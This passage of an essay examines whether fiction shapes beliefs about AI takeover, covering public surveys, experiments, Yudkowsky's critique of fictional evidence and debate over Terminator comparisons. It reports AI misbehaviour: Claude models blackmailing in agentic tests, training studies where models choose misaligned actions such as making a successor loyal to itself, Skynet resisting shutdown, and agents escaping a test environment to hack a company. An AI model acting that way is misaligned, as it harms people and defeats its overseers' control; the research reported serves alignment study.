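| Amodei, 2024 | *The Player of Games* | No evidence | Uses it to support a claim | Uses it to make a future attractive |
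| Musk, 2015–2025 | The Culture novels | Probably | No evidence | Probably |

Most of these entries show what a speaker wanted an audience to understand. Someone who has already reached a conclusion will naturally look for a familiar story to explain it, so the citation doesn't show whether the story came before or after the belief.

The physicist Leo Szilard left a better kind of record, because he named the story, the belief and the decision that followed, and the dates fit. In 1932 he read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, which describes atomic bombs, and the following year he worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. He later explained that he knew what it would mean because he had read Wells, so he didn't want his patent to become public. He assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

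Vinge comes closest to this among the people in the table, but the belief he reports is about prediction in general. Yudkowsky's account is as specific as Szilard's, although the passage that moved him was an author's commentary and not a story. The evidence about machine custody itself is weaker still. Iceman said he changed his mind because of how real AI systems behaved, and Pressman was describing other readers. I. J. Good's tribute to science fiction and the leaders' enthusiasm for the Culture are fairly good evidence that stories supply questions and hopes, but poor evidence that any expert thinks captivity is more likely because of a story.

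### When the reader is a machine

Stories might also affect AI more directly. Language models learn from text that includes fiction about AI, and a model might come to behave like the AIs in those stories. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites Alex Reisner's analysis in *The Atlantic*, which found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. But books made up only 4.5 percent of LLaMA's training text, so novels would account for about 1.5 percent if they were as long as other books, and few novels are about AI. Plot summaries, fan discussions and essays on the web add more text about AI stories.

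In May 2026 Anthropic connected this to the blackmail experiments described earlier. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues concluded that Claude's safety training had mostly covered ordinary chats, and that when Claude was running a company's email, it drew on what it had learned earlier about how an AI would act in such a drama. They thought it had "most likely" learned this from science fiction.

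To change those expectations, they trained models on new documents discussing Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how Claude should think and behave, and on stories about AIs that behaved well. Together, the documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Adding about 12,000 of the stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although many of the stories were only about difficult conversations. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter public version, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in that test, though several other changes to training contributed.

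These results show that good stories can help, but not that bad stories caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude behaved worse when the AI in a test had another name, which suggests that it was drawing on expectations about AIs in general. But they didn't train a model without science fiction to see whether it would blackmail less. Some coverage was less cautious, such as Leistner (2026), headlined *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*. Anthropic's own wording, quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), was "internet text that portrays AI as evil", which covers much more than fiction.

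Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to the missing experiment. They trained small models from scratch on different collections of text, then tested them on thousands of scenarios, each with a choice between a well-behaved and a misaligned action. In one scenario, taken from *AI 2027*, the model had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself.

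| Training text | Misaligned choices | Misaligned choices in scenarios the added text didn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, but the filter removed research and news as well as novels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. The documents about misaligned AIs had only a small effect, and none in the scenarios they didn't cover. After further training as assistants, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those documents throughout the first stage chose misaligned actions 21 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may need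 to learn what bad behaviour looks like before later training can discourage it. But when they added the documents only towards the end of the first stage, the final models chose misaligned actions more often than the ordinary one, 42 to 43 percent of the time.

They also tried actual stories, including public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a steadfast AI companion. The stories worked much less well than the documents, perhaps because much of their text is plot and scenery, or because the documents resembled the test. Anthropic may have got better results because it used larger models, or because its stories explain why a character makes a decision. Kutasov and colleagues say they aren't sure what makes such stories work.

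Later training can easily undo the effect of such text. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, gave a model 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about a charter for assigning trading ships fairly. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13 percent, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. If 164 examples can outweigh 190 million tokens of text, decades of films about evil computers may affect a model's behaviour less than what developers train it to do.

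But a small number of stories can have a large effect if they come late in training. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful person began giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The model then gave harmful advice in 16 percent of chats in which a user insulted it, but never when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 percent of chats in which a user insulted it.

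The researchers also found that the model copied helpful characters more readily than dismissive ones, apparently because the helpful ones were more like it. If this holds for fiction about machines, AM may be a less dangerous example than the humanoids, since an assistant that has learned to be patient and polite has more in common with a machine that greets Underhill by name, offers to help, and won't let him open his own door than with a computer that hates everyone. Nobody has tested this, and the stories in the experiment were short exercises written by a model, with no machines in them.

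## Does fiction change what the public expects of AI?

Most research on fiction and beliefs about AI has studied the general public, and much of it dates from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Few people then had first-hand experience of AI beyond simple requests to assistants like Siri, so they had little to weigh against what they saw in films and news. If fiction strongly shapes what the public expects, its effect should be clearer in these older surveys than in newer ones.

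### What people say about AI

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the UK and weighted the answers to represent the population. They wrote one statement for each of the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in stories about AI. For each statement, they asked people whether they had heard the idea "in the media or in conversation", how they felt about it, and whether they thought it was likely to come true. People rated their feelings and expectations on ten-point scales, and the table counts only answers in the three lowest or three highest points.

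| Statement about what AI might do | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do more everyday tasks for us (ease) | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| Make us over-reliant and replace people (obsolescence) | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| Improve medicine until we live forever (immortality) | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% | 28% |
| Make us more machine than human (inhumanity) | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% | 30% |
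| Become the perfect friend (gratification) | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| Please us so well that we prefer it to people (alienation) | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% | 25% |
| Strengthen our military (dominance) | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
| Let computers become more powerful than us (uprising) | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |

The last statement comes closest to describing an AI takeover, and almost twice as many people thought it likely as unlikely. But it leaves out what the computers would do with their power, so people picturing AM, the humanoids or chess programs could all have agreed with it.

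Cave and colleagues' survey described AI as a perfect friend, "ready to meet our every desire". They wrote the statement as a hope, but nearly three times as many people were concerned as excited. It also describes CelestAI, the AI in "Friendship is Optimal", fairly well, so readers who want that story's ending are probably unusual. The same survey found people fairly evenly divided on living forever.

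None of this shows where people got their ideas, because the question about whether they had heard them did not separate films, newspapers and friends. When Cave and colleagues asked people to describe AI to a friend, 156 of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. They named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, *The Terminator*, *Star Trek*, *I, Robot* and *Star Wars*, but nobody named *The Matrix*. People on higher incomes were more likely than those on lower incomes to have heard that computers might become more powerful than us (47 percent versus 39 percent). This surprised Cave and colleagues, because British tabloids often illustrate even harmless AI news with pictures of the Terminator.

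In March 2020, a larger American survey asked a representative sample of 1,936 adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022, *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*). About 11 percent mentioned science fiction, most often *The Terminator* or its computer, Skynet, which 35 people named. Another 13 percent mentioned some danger, including 56 people, or 3 percent of the sample, who said that AI would end the world or take over. The researchers counted those two answers together, so their figures don't show how many of the 56 imagined any survivors.

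These numbers are small for films as famous as *The Terminator*. However, most people wrote only a word or short phrase, and a person who wrote "robots" may have learned to picture AI as a robot from films. The low numbers are therefore weak evidence that films influenced few people.

### How realistic *The Matrix* seems

In spring 2020, Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans, chosen to match the census for age, education and gender, for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022). They asked how realistic the portrayal of AI was in each of fifteen films, series and games. Fifty-one percent called *The Matrix* unrealistic and 29 percent called it realistic, which made it one of the three least believable works on the list. *WALL-E* split people evenly, at 42 percent each. Fifty-seven percent called the television series *Black Mirror*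 realistic, the highest share for any work on the list.

Respondents could give only one answer, so the question doesn't show which part of a work they were judging. A viewer could find Agent Smith plausible and the human power plant absurd. But most people evidently don't take the film's account of AI at face value.

Nader and colleagues also asked people to tick everything on a list that AI might be able to do. About 19 percent ticked taking over the world, compared with 51 percent for replacing human jobs. Only 7 percent ticked feeling emotion, which a machine would presumably need to do to hate anyone as AM does. Some people may have been thinking only of existing systems, so the answers aren't quite forecasts.

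Before the survey, the researchers ran focus groups with university staff and with students of computer science and of film and television. Participants watched clips from films including *Terminator 2*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Her*. Only one thought a doomsday scenario was realistic, and that person's scenario was unlike the films. They expected that a superintelligence, very smart in one way and extremely stupid in another, would destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. This is close to what theorists of misaligned AI describe, so a person can reject the films' version of a danger and still take the danger seriously.

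### Do science fiction viewers expect something different?

If films shaped expectations, people who got their information about AI from entertainment should be more likely than others to expect a takeover. Nader and colleagues found no significant difference. They did find that people who thought entertainment media depict AI realistically were about 1.3 times as likely to think it could take over the world. Of the 455 people who thought the depictions realistic, 24 percent said a takeover was possible, compared with 19 percent of the 175 who disagreed. With groups this small, that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers report the difference as significant, perhaps because their test also included people who had no view on realism.

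People who found fiction realistic weren't generally more fearful of AI. They were more likely than the doubters to be optimistic about its future, and less likely to think it could replace human jobs (54 percent compared with 69 percent). Perhaps people who enjoy thinking about advanced machines find stories about them more believable. Someone might also call *The Terminator* realistic because they already expected a takeover.

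Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,205 of their respondents again about six months later, so they could check whether watching science fiction predicted later changes in support for AI. They scored support from 0 to 4 and frequency of viewing from 0 to 3. After they adjusted for age, sex, education, politics and other differences, each step up in viewing was associated with 0.04 more points of support in the first survey and predicted a further change of 0.02 points by the second. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero, but each step up in following technology news predicted a 0.10-point rise in support.

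Later papers have cited this study as evidence that science fiction viewers are more favourable to AI, but this was true only of some viewers. Among people who followed technology news nearly every day, the predicted support score was 2.89 for those who watched the most science fiction and 2.30 for those who watched the least. Among people who watched the most science fiction, the score was 1.77 for those who often talked about technology with friends and family and 2.65 for those who seldom did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly favourable to AI, made the friendly machines in fiction seem more credible, and that conversations tended to be about the menacing ones.

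That explanation is plausible, but the study didn't record what anyone watched or discussed. The three combinations of habits tested added less than one percentage point to the 48.5 percent of variation already explained, and the researchers warn against overstating the result.

The same data show more clearly that people who watched more science fiction were more likely to mention a science fiction portrayal when asked what AI brought to mind. The odds rose by a factor of about 1.3 with each step up in viewing, so the most frequent viewers had a little over twice the odds of the least frequent. But frequent viewers were no more likely to mention a danger, and people who mentioned a film or series were no more or less supportive of AI than anyone else. This supports the first of the three ways a story can affect a judgment, bringing something to mind. It provides no evidence of the third,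 changing how good or bad AI seems, and the survey had no questions about how likely anything was.

### Support for uploading

In "Friendship is Optimal", people survive by having their minds uploaded to a computer. In a February 2024 survey, 1,015 American adults answered questions about whether they supported or opposed developing this technology and how likely they thought people were to develop it. Average support was 1.72 on a scale from 0 to 4, slightly on the side of opposition.

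Support for uploading was 0.31 points higher with each step up in science fiction viewing, so it differed by about 0.93 points, or almost a quarter of the scale, between the lowest and highest of the four viewing levels. Viewing had no overall link with how likely people thought the technology was, but people who felt more immersed in what they watched thought it slightly more likely, by 0.09 points a step on a scale from 0 to 3.

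This seems consistent with stories making uploading attractive without making it much more believable, and with Pressman's impression that "Friendship is Optimal" leaves readers wanting pony heaven. But the measure of immersion, which stands in for the narrative transportation that Green and Brock studied, partly reflects whether a person watches regularly, because the researchers asked only people who watched at least a few times a month how immersed they felt and scored everyone else as zero. The survey was also about technology that people might develop, and someone could support that but still refuse repeated offers of uploading from a machine that had taken over the world.

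The larger difficulty is self-selection, because people choose what they watch. Suppose that 300 people in a town of 1,000 are enthusiastic about technology and that films have no effect on anyone.

| | Enthusiasts | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 300 | 700 |
| Share who watch science fiction | 80% | 30% |
| Share who support uploading, whether or not they watch | 60% | 20% |

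Of the 450 viewers, 240 are enthusiasts and 210 are not, and 186 (41 percent) support uploading. Of the 550 people who don't watch, 134 (24 percent) support it. A survey would show a 17-point gap between viewers and non-viewers, all of it due to who chose to watch.

Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people who are alike in other respects. The uploading survey controlled for age, sex, income, religion, politics and interest in science news, among other things. But researchers can control only for traits they measure, and a long-standing fascination with machines is hard to measure with a few questions. Each step up in interest in science news was associated with 0.42 points more support for uploading, a larger difference than for science fiction. That could mean news is more persuasive than fiction, or that people who like the idea of uploading follow science news.

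Smaller surveys have the same problem, but worse. *Shaping Machines in Our Image*, by Negi, Negi and colleagues, surveyed 151 students at one Indian university to study how science fiction films influence views of AI. Even if the students had been a random sample of the country, a percentage based on so few could be wrong by eight points either way. A single round of questions also can't show whether films changed the students' views. The researchers describe the work as exploratory, and it should be treated that way.

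### What experiments have found

An experiment avoids self-selection by randomly assigning people to see a story or an image. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran one because supporters of autonomous weapons accuse opponents, who call the weapons "killer robots", of using science fiction to frighten people. They described it on Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain their research.

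A survey of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans tested whether the phrase "killer robots" changed people's opinions of autonomous weapons. Respondents also reported which of several popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half did this before the questions about weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half did it afterwards. Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

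People who had seen many of the films were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they were asked about the films first. Their greater opposition could reflect self-selection, but the question order was random, so its effect is better evidence that the films influenced opinion. The effect fits the availability heuristic, since a reminder can bring examples to mind only for people who have examples to remember. However, Carpenter and Young found it only among the keenest viewers, and results for small groups within a survey often fail to replicate.

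A survey that mentioned *The Matrix* just before asking about AI would therefore probably change few people's answers. But the reminder was only a list of titles that took moments to read, so this kind of experiment can't show how a two-hour film affects someone who has never seen anything like it.

Pictures may affect opinions of AI more when the accompanying text makes the same point. In an experiment that Brewer and colleagues describe, James Bingaman and others gave people a text that presented AI either as a source of progress or as a Pandora's box. Some also saw pictures of friendly helper robots, and others saw pictures of menacing machines such as Skynet and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. Support for AI was highest among people who got the hopeful text with friendly robots and lowest among those who got the frightening text with menacing ones.

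In a 2018 University of Delaware thesis, Obozintsev found that a message combining hope with a Pandora's box warning produced stronger positive emotions, but that neither theme had any other clear effect on people's feelings or opinions about AI. Participants did bring up images of threatening computers and killer robots in their own written answers. They evidently had these images in mind already, and the messages did little to change what they concluded from them.

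Only one well-known set of experiments used substantial pieces of fiction about life under an oppressive power, and the oppressors were human. For a 2018 paper, the political scientists Calvert Jones and Celia Paris had some people read and watch excerpts from dystopian series such as *The Hunger Games*, in which a government makes children fight to the death. They were then about eight percentage points more likely than a comparison group to say that violent protest or armed rebellion could be justified. A violent but non-dystopian action film didn't have this effect. The dystopian excerpts didn't lower people's trust in their own government.

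This is the closest parallel to what a custody story might do. Fiction changed what people thought was right to do under an oppressive ruler, without convincing them that their own rulers were oppressive. A reader of "With Folded Hands" might similarly decide that Underhill was right to try to destroy the central brain, and be no more worried that real machines will take over. The parallel is imperfect because the heroine of *The Hunger Games* helps bring down her government, while Underhill fails and ends up pretending to be happy. Williamson's story might just as easily persuade readers that resistance is pointless.

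The largest experiments tested news headlines, not fiction. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three, with 10,800 participants in total. The headlines presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described harm it was already doing, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. People worried more about these present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

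The experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* blamed popular culture for polarised opinions about AI and thought stories about superintelligence might distract people from more pressing problems. Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the worry about distraction, at least for headlines and in the short term. They also show that brief messages can change how concerned people are about a catastrophe, so it would be surprising if a gripping film never could. But neither these experiments nor the expert surveys show whether participants expected machines to kill them or keep them alive.

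These studies are consistent with the mixed findings in Pintér's review of the field. Most of the effects are small or limited to people who already know the genre well, and some run in opposite directions.

### Could fiction explain why the public worries more than experts?

The American public is much more pessimistic about AI than the people who study it. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 76 percent of the AI experts it surveyed, but only 24 percent of American adults, expected AI to benefit them personally. Forty-three percent of the public and 15 percent of the experts expected it to harm them. Similarly, 73 percent of the experts and 23 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next twenty years.

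*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared the two groups in more detail. The journal *AI & Society* published the study in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*. About 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts judged how likely, risky and beneficial each of 71 short scenarios was, and how good or bad it was overall. The scenarios covered subjects from healthcare and jobs to art and warfare.

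Compared with the public, the experts rated the scenarios as more likely, less risky, more useful and better overall. In their overall judgments, the public gave a point of risk about half as much weight as a point of benefit, and the experts gave it about a third as much. For a scenario with 30 points of benefit and 60 of risk, the two would therefore roughly cancel out for the public, while the experts would still rate it positively, by about 10 points.

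Neither study tested whether films cause this gap, and experts have seen the same films. Experts also differ from the public in ways unrelated to stories, such as earning a living from AI and knowing more about how it works. Fiction might still affect the two groups differently if expert knowledge makes it easier to dismiss a frightening plot, but nobody has shown this.

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* compared American opinion in 2024 and 2025 and found no improvement, although more people had started using AI. People were more negative about AI science than about climate science or science in general, and their greatest concern was unintended consequences. Williamson wrote about unintended consequences, but they are also a common theme in the news, and the paper leaves open whether anything people read or watch causes the concern.

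### The missing question about captivity

No one appears to have published an experiment in which people were given a story about machines keeping humanity alive and then asked what they expected AI to do. Pollsters also don't appear to have asked how likely captivity would be compared with extinction. The YouGov poll and De Brigard's experiment, both described earlier, come closest.

An experiment could fill the gap at modest expense. Researchers could write a short story about a household that takes in a helpful machine, and give it three endings: the machines kill everyone, they confine people to keep them safe, or people keep control. They would randomly assign participants to read one of these versions or an equally absorbing story that doesn't mention AI. Because the three versions would share their characters, style and opening pages, any difference between their readers would come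 from the ending.

The researchers should first ask people to describe in their own words what might happen to humanity if AI took over, which would show whether the story had brought custody to mind. This question has to come first because a list of possible answers would mention custody to everyone. Next, people would estimate the chance of a takeover, then divide 100 chances among its possible outcomes, such as nobody surviving, machines keeping people under conditions they can't change, or machines ignoring whoever was left.

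Measuring how bad people think custody would be requires a different kind of question. Researchers could ask people to choose between certain life under the humanoids and a gamble between extinction and the best future they can imagine. If extinction is rated 0 and the best future 100, someone who finds the two options equally attractive when the gamble carries a 30 percent chance of extinction values life under the humanoids at 70. Some readers would rate life under AM below zero, so researchers would first have to ask whether people would prefer extinction.

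The size of the experiment depends on how much people's estimates vary. Suppose the answers typically differ from the average by about 25 percentage points, and the researchers want to detect a story that moves the average by 5. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, they need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 5² ≈ 392 people in each group

or nearly 1,600 in all. They should also question everyone again some weeks later, since an opinion that lasts only until dinner isn't very interesting. Brewer and colleagues managed to reach 62 percent of their sample a second time. At that rate, the experiment would have to start with about 2,500 people, fewer than a quarter of the number in Hoes and Gilardi's.

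Even a well-run experiment would have trouble measuring the influence of *The Matrix*, because many participants would have known the film for years. If a story that ends with machines confining people didn't change anyone's estimates of AI risk, the researchers couldn't tell whether such stories have no effect or whether the film had already influenced the participants.

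## Is it a mistake to reason about AI from stories?

An experiment could show that a story raised people's estimates of how likely machine custody is without showing whether the new estimates were more accurate. Someone who had never thought of custody may be right to start considering it because of a story, but it would be a mistake to treat the story as a report of what machines do.

Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of this warning in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He wrote that more than half the time, when he brought up advanced AI, people first responded by mentioning the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. None of them claimed the stories were true, but he thought the stories still distorted the conversation.

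### What Yudkowsky objects to

Yudkowsky argues that correcting for writers' preference for events that make good stories wouldn't be enough, because stories don't contain probabilities. A novelist has to pick one outcome, while a forecaster can assign probabilities to several. He illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a weapon aboard an alien spacecraft, and the weapon is a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent and a black disc from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45 percent. Similarly, Williamson had to decide whether the humanoids' brain surgery worked, while a forecaster could have left the question open.

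The reader also gets all of the author's choices together, under a short label. "The Matrix" stands for a war, a defeat, a power plant made of people and a simulated 1999. Two people who agree that the future might be "like *The Matrix*" may have different parts of it in mind. Yudkowsky associated the film with robot armies that defeat humanity after a long struggle. That part of the story doesn't explain why the machines keep anyone alive.

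People who use a story as a label for the future tend to argue about the story. Yudkowsky complains that journalists ask him whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, which he compares to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich. Someone who starts from *The Matrix* asks who would win the war, and is less likely to ask how many kinds of mind an AI could have or how much depends on the way people build the first ones.

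Yudkowsky thinks people who have watched *Terminator 2* talk as though its nuclear war had happened on some other planet and could serve as a precedent. He doesn't think they believe the film, since they didn't hide in fallout shelters on August 29, 1997, the day the war begins. He once made a similar mistake himself. Someone cited a character from Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* as evidence that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional person.

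It is hard to tell how many people reason this way. In the survey on autonomous weapons described earlier, Carpenter and Young let people explain their views in their own words. They reported on the site Good Authority that only a few people gave science fiction as a reason to fear machines that decide whom to kill. The others gave moral and tactical reasons, though films may have influenced some of them without their noticing.

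### The 100-bit proposition

Yudkowsky writes that anyone who begins by asking whether AIs will put us into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, is jumping to a "100-bit proposition" without the 98 bits of evidence needed to make it worth considering.

A bit of evidence is an amount that doubles the odds in favour of a claim:

new odds = old odds × 2^(bits of evidence)

A claim that starts 100 bits down is about as unlikely as correctly guessing 100 coin tosses in a row. The odds against it are 2^100 to 1, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ to 1.

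| Bits of evidence for the claim | Odds in favour | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1.3 × 10³⁰ | Practically zero |
| 50 | 1 to 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | Practically zero |
| 98 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 105 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

Seven more bits of evidence raise the claim's probability from 20 to 97 percent, so nearly all of the evidence is needed just to make it a serious candidate. A film can make the claim seem like one without supplying any of that evidence. People then debate whether it is true as if the odds had been fairly even from the start.

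Yudkowsky chose 100 bits as an illustration, and the right number depends on how much of the film a person means. A future with pods, a simulated 1999 and agents in dark suits is so specific that even 100 bits may be too few. "Machines keep people alive under conditions they can't change" is much less specific, and someone who gives it a 2 percent chance needs fewer than six bits of evidence to reach even odds. So the argument is very strong against the film as a forecast but fairly weak against considering machine custody, an idea people can also reach by thinking about what an AI might want.

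The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a story combines several plausible details. Suppose someone thinks each of these has a 60 percent chance of being true: people and machines fight a war, the machines win, they keep people alive, they hold them in pods, and they connect them to a simulation. If the details are independent, the chance that all five are true is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 7.8 percent

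Most people would probably guess a much higher figure, because no single detail seems unlikely. The details of a good story usually aren't independent, though. For example, machines that kept people in pods would have an obvious reason to keep their minds occupied. If a simulation were 95 percent likely given the pods, the probability of the whole story would rise to about 12 percent.

However, a low probability for one story doesn't make the whole category unlikely. If custody could happen in ten ways, each with a 2 percent chance, and at most one of them could happen, the chance of some kind of custody would be 20 percent. The same reasoning applies to realistic forecasts such as *AI 2027*, whose many specific events are very unlikely to all happen as written.

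### Does Skynet use up too much worry?

Yudkowsky is concerned with how people think about AI, while Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, are more concerned with what people neglect while they think about it. The sociologist Max Weber used "charisma" for the quality that leads people to treat someone as having superhuman or at least exceptional powers. Agar and Vilaça apply the word to threats, much as conservationists already apply it to species. The Siberian tiger, a charismatic species, gets far more public concern than the endangered sandy blind mole-rat. In their view, Skynet, the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the Terminator films, is a charismatic threat like the tiger, and climate change is closer to the mole-rat.

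They distinguish between worrying more because of new evidence, which they call an intrinsic cause, and worrying more for any other reason, which they call extrinsic. Their example is *The Last of Us*, a television series in which a fungus infects most of humanity. A paper documenting that such fungi had begun to infect mice would be a good reason to worry more about them, but a well-acted series isn't. They think ChatGPT's abilities justified some additional worry about superintelligence, but that part of the increase came from films.

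Agar and Vilaça's argument relies on the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a film that adds to one concern reduces another. The evidence for this is mixed. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after the pandemic had begun. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents considered climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19. The headline experiments described earlier, from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), also suggest that one concern need not reduce another.

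Both results concern what individuals worry about. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were people, it is still an open question whether talk of existential risk affects which problems institutions fund and regulate. A legislature can hold only a limited number of hearings, so existential risk could take time from other problems there even if voters can worry about both.

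Agar and Vilaça don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, so they can't show that people worry about it too much. They allow that *The Day After Tomorrow*, which wildly exaggerated climate change, may have accidentally brought public concern closer to the right level. If the danger from AI is as great as Hubinger thinks, *The Terminator* may have done the same.

Agar and Vilaça's argument works better as a comparison between AI risks. Skynet makes it easy to think of machines that hunt people down and harder to think of machines that neglect or shelter them. They recommend "imagination insurance", which means listing as many possible threats as we can before deciding how much attention each one deserves. Similarly, a travel insurer has to think of lost luggage as well as kidnapping. They would also ask people whose ideas about the future are less influenced by Hollywood. When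 Agar visited Tonga in 2019, he was struck by how differently people there approached the subject.

### Is AI risk like *The Terminator*?

Many people who work on AI risk dislike the comparison with *The Terminator*. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that the films had damaged the field, because a story about robots that come to hate humanity makes the real concern sound ridiculous. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer called skluug replied that the comparison is fair, because the films are plausible for the same two reasons that AI is dangerous. People may build an AI more powerful than they are, and it may not share their goals.

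The complaint about loathing is also wrong about the films. In *The Terminator*, a soldier explains that the computer "saw all people as a threat". In *Terminator 2*, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back. Skynet acts to protect itself, which is close to what theorists expect from an AI that needs to keep running to achieve its goals. Skluug suspects that critics are confusing Skynet with Agent Smith, who compares humanity to a plague in *The Matrix*.

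Skluug concedes that the time travel in *The Terminator* is silly, and that the war is much too even for a fight against a superintelligence, since the films would be dull if people had no chance. But Skluug thinks a critic who objects to the even fight should say that the real danger is worse than the films, not that it is nothing like them. Skluug also thinks that denying the resemblance backfires. Someone who hears that AI risk isn't like *The Terminator*, and then hears about a machine that kills everyone, may conclude that they have misunderstood or that the speaker is hiding something.

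The defence holds up on the cause of the danger, but the comparison also suggests things skluug doesn't want to defend. Anyone who thinks of Skynet will probably picture humanoid robots and a war that people can win with enough courage. They may conclude that the answer is to avoid building armed robots, which would do nothing about a program that works through bank accounts and email. They will also assume that a takeover means extermination, although an AI with more power than people and different goals might kill them, ignore them or keep them.

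AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, takes a position between the two sides. It lists what the Terminator films get right, including an arms race that makes Skynet hard to avoid, and advises readers to take such comparisons "as illustrations rather than arguments". By that standard, Yudkowsky can consistently object to fictional evidence and still name a scenario after Ellison's title. The order matters, because an illustration that comes after an argument can't replace it. In practice, illustration and argument may be hard to keep apart, since many readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* will probably remember its story about Sable best.

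### Why people reach for fiction

In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner says he thinks people talk about Skynet because they are using the availability heuristic, and history has very few examples of events that nearly ended the world, and even fewer caused by a new technology. The best real comparison he had seen was with gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Since experts have the same shortage of examples, he was surprised only that they didn't mention *The Terminator* more often.

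Drezner explains why people reason about AI from stories but doesn't justify it. A lack of real cases is a reason to be unsure, and a film can't replace them any more than a novel about Mars can replace soil samples. If he is right, though, people will probably rely on fiction less as real cases accumulate.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, was holding focus groups with American conservatives and liberals at the time. Its memo, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), describes two rounds. In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. This persuaded liberals fairly well and conservatives hardly at all. In August, the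 firm replaced the warnings with an account of the attack, which most participants hadn't heard of. Many were horrified, and the firm reports that they no longer dismissed future risks as fearmongering.

However, participants in August brought up films and television series, including *2001*, *The Terminator*, *Maximum Overdrive* and episodes of *Star Trek*, so hearing about a real case evidently didn't stop them from thinking of fictional ones. Engagious suggests this was because the August script openly acknowledged that AI risk sounds like Hollywood. The memo contains no figures, and the script changed in more than one way between rounds, so we can't tell from it how much of the difference was due to the real case. The only work on the memo's list that comes close to machine custody is *I, Robot*. In the 2004 film of that name, a computer tries to confine people for their own protection,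 and they defeat it.

### Stories and thought experiments

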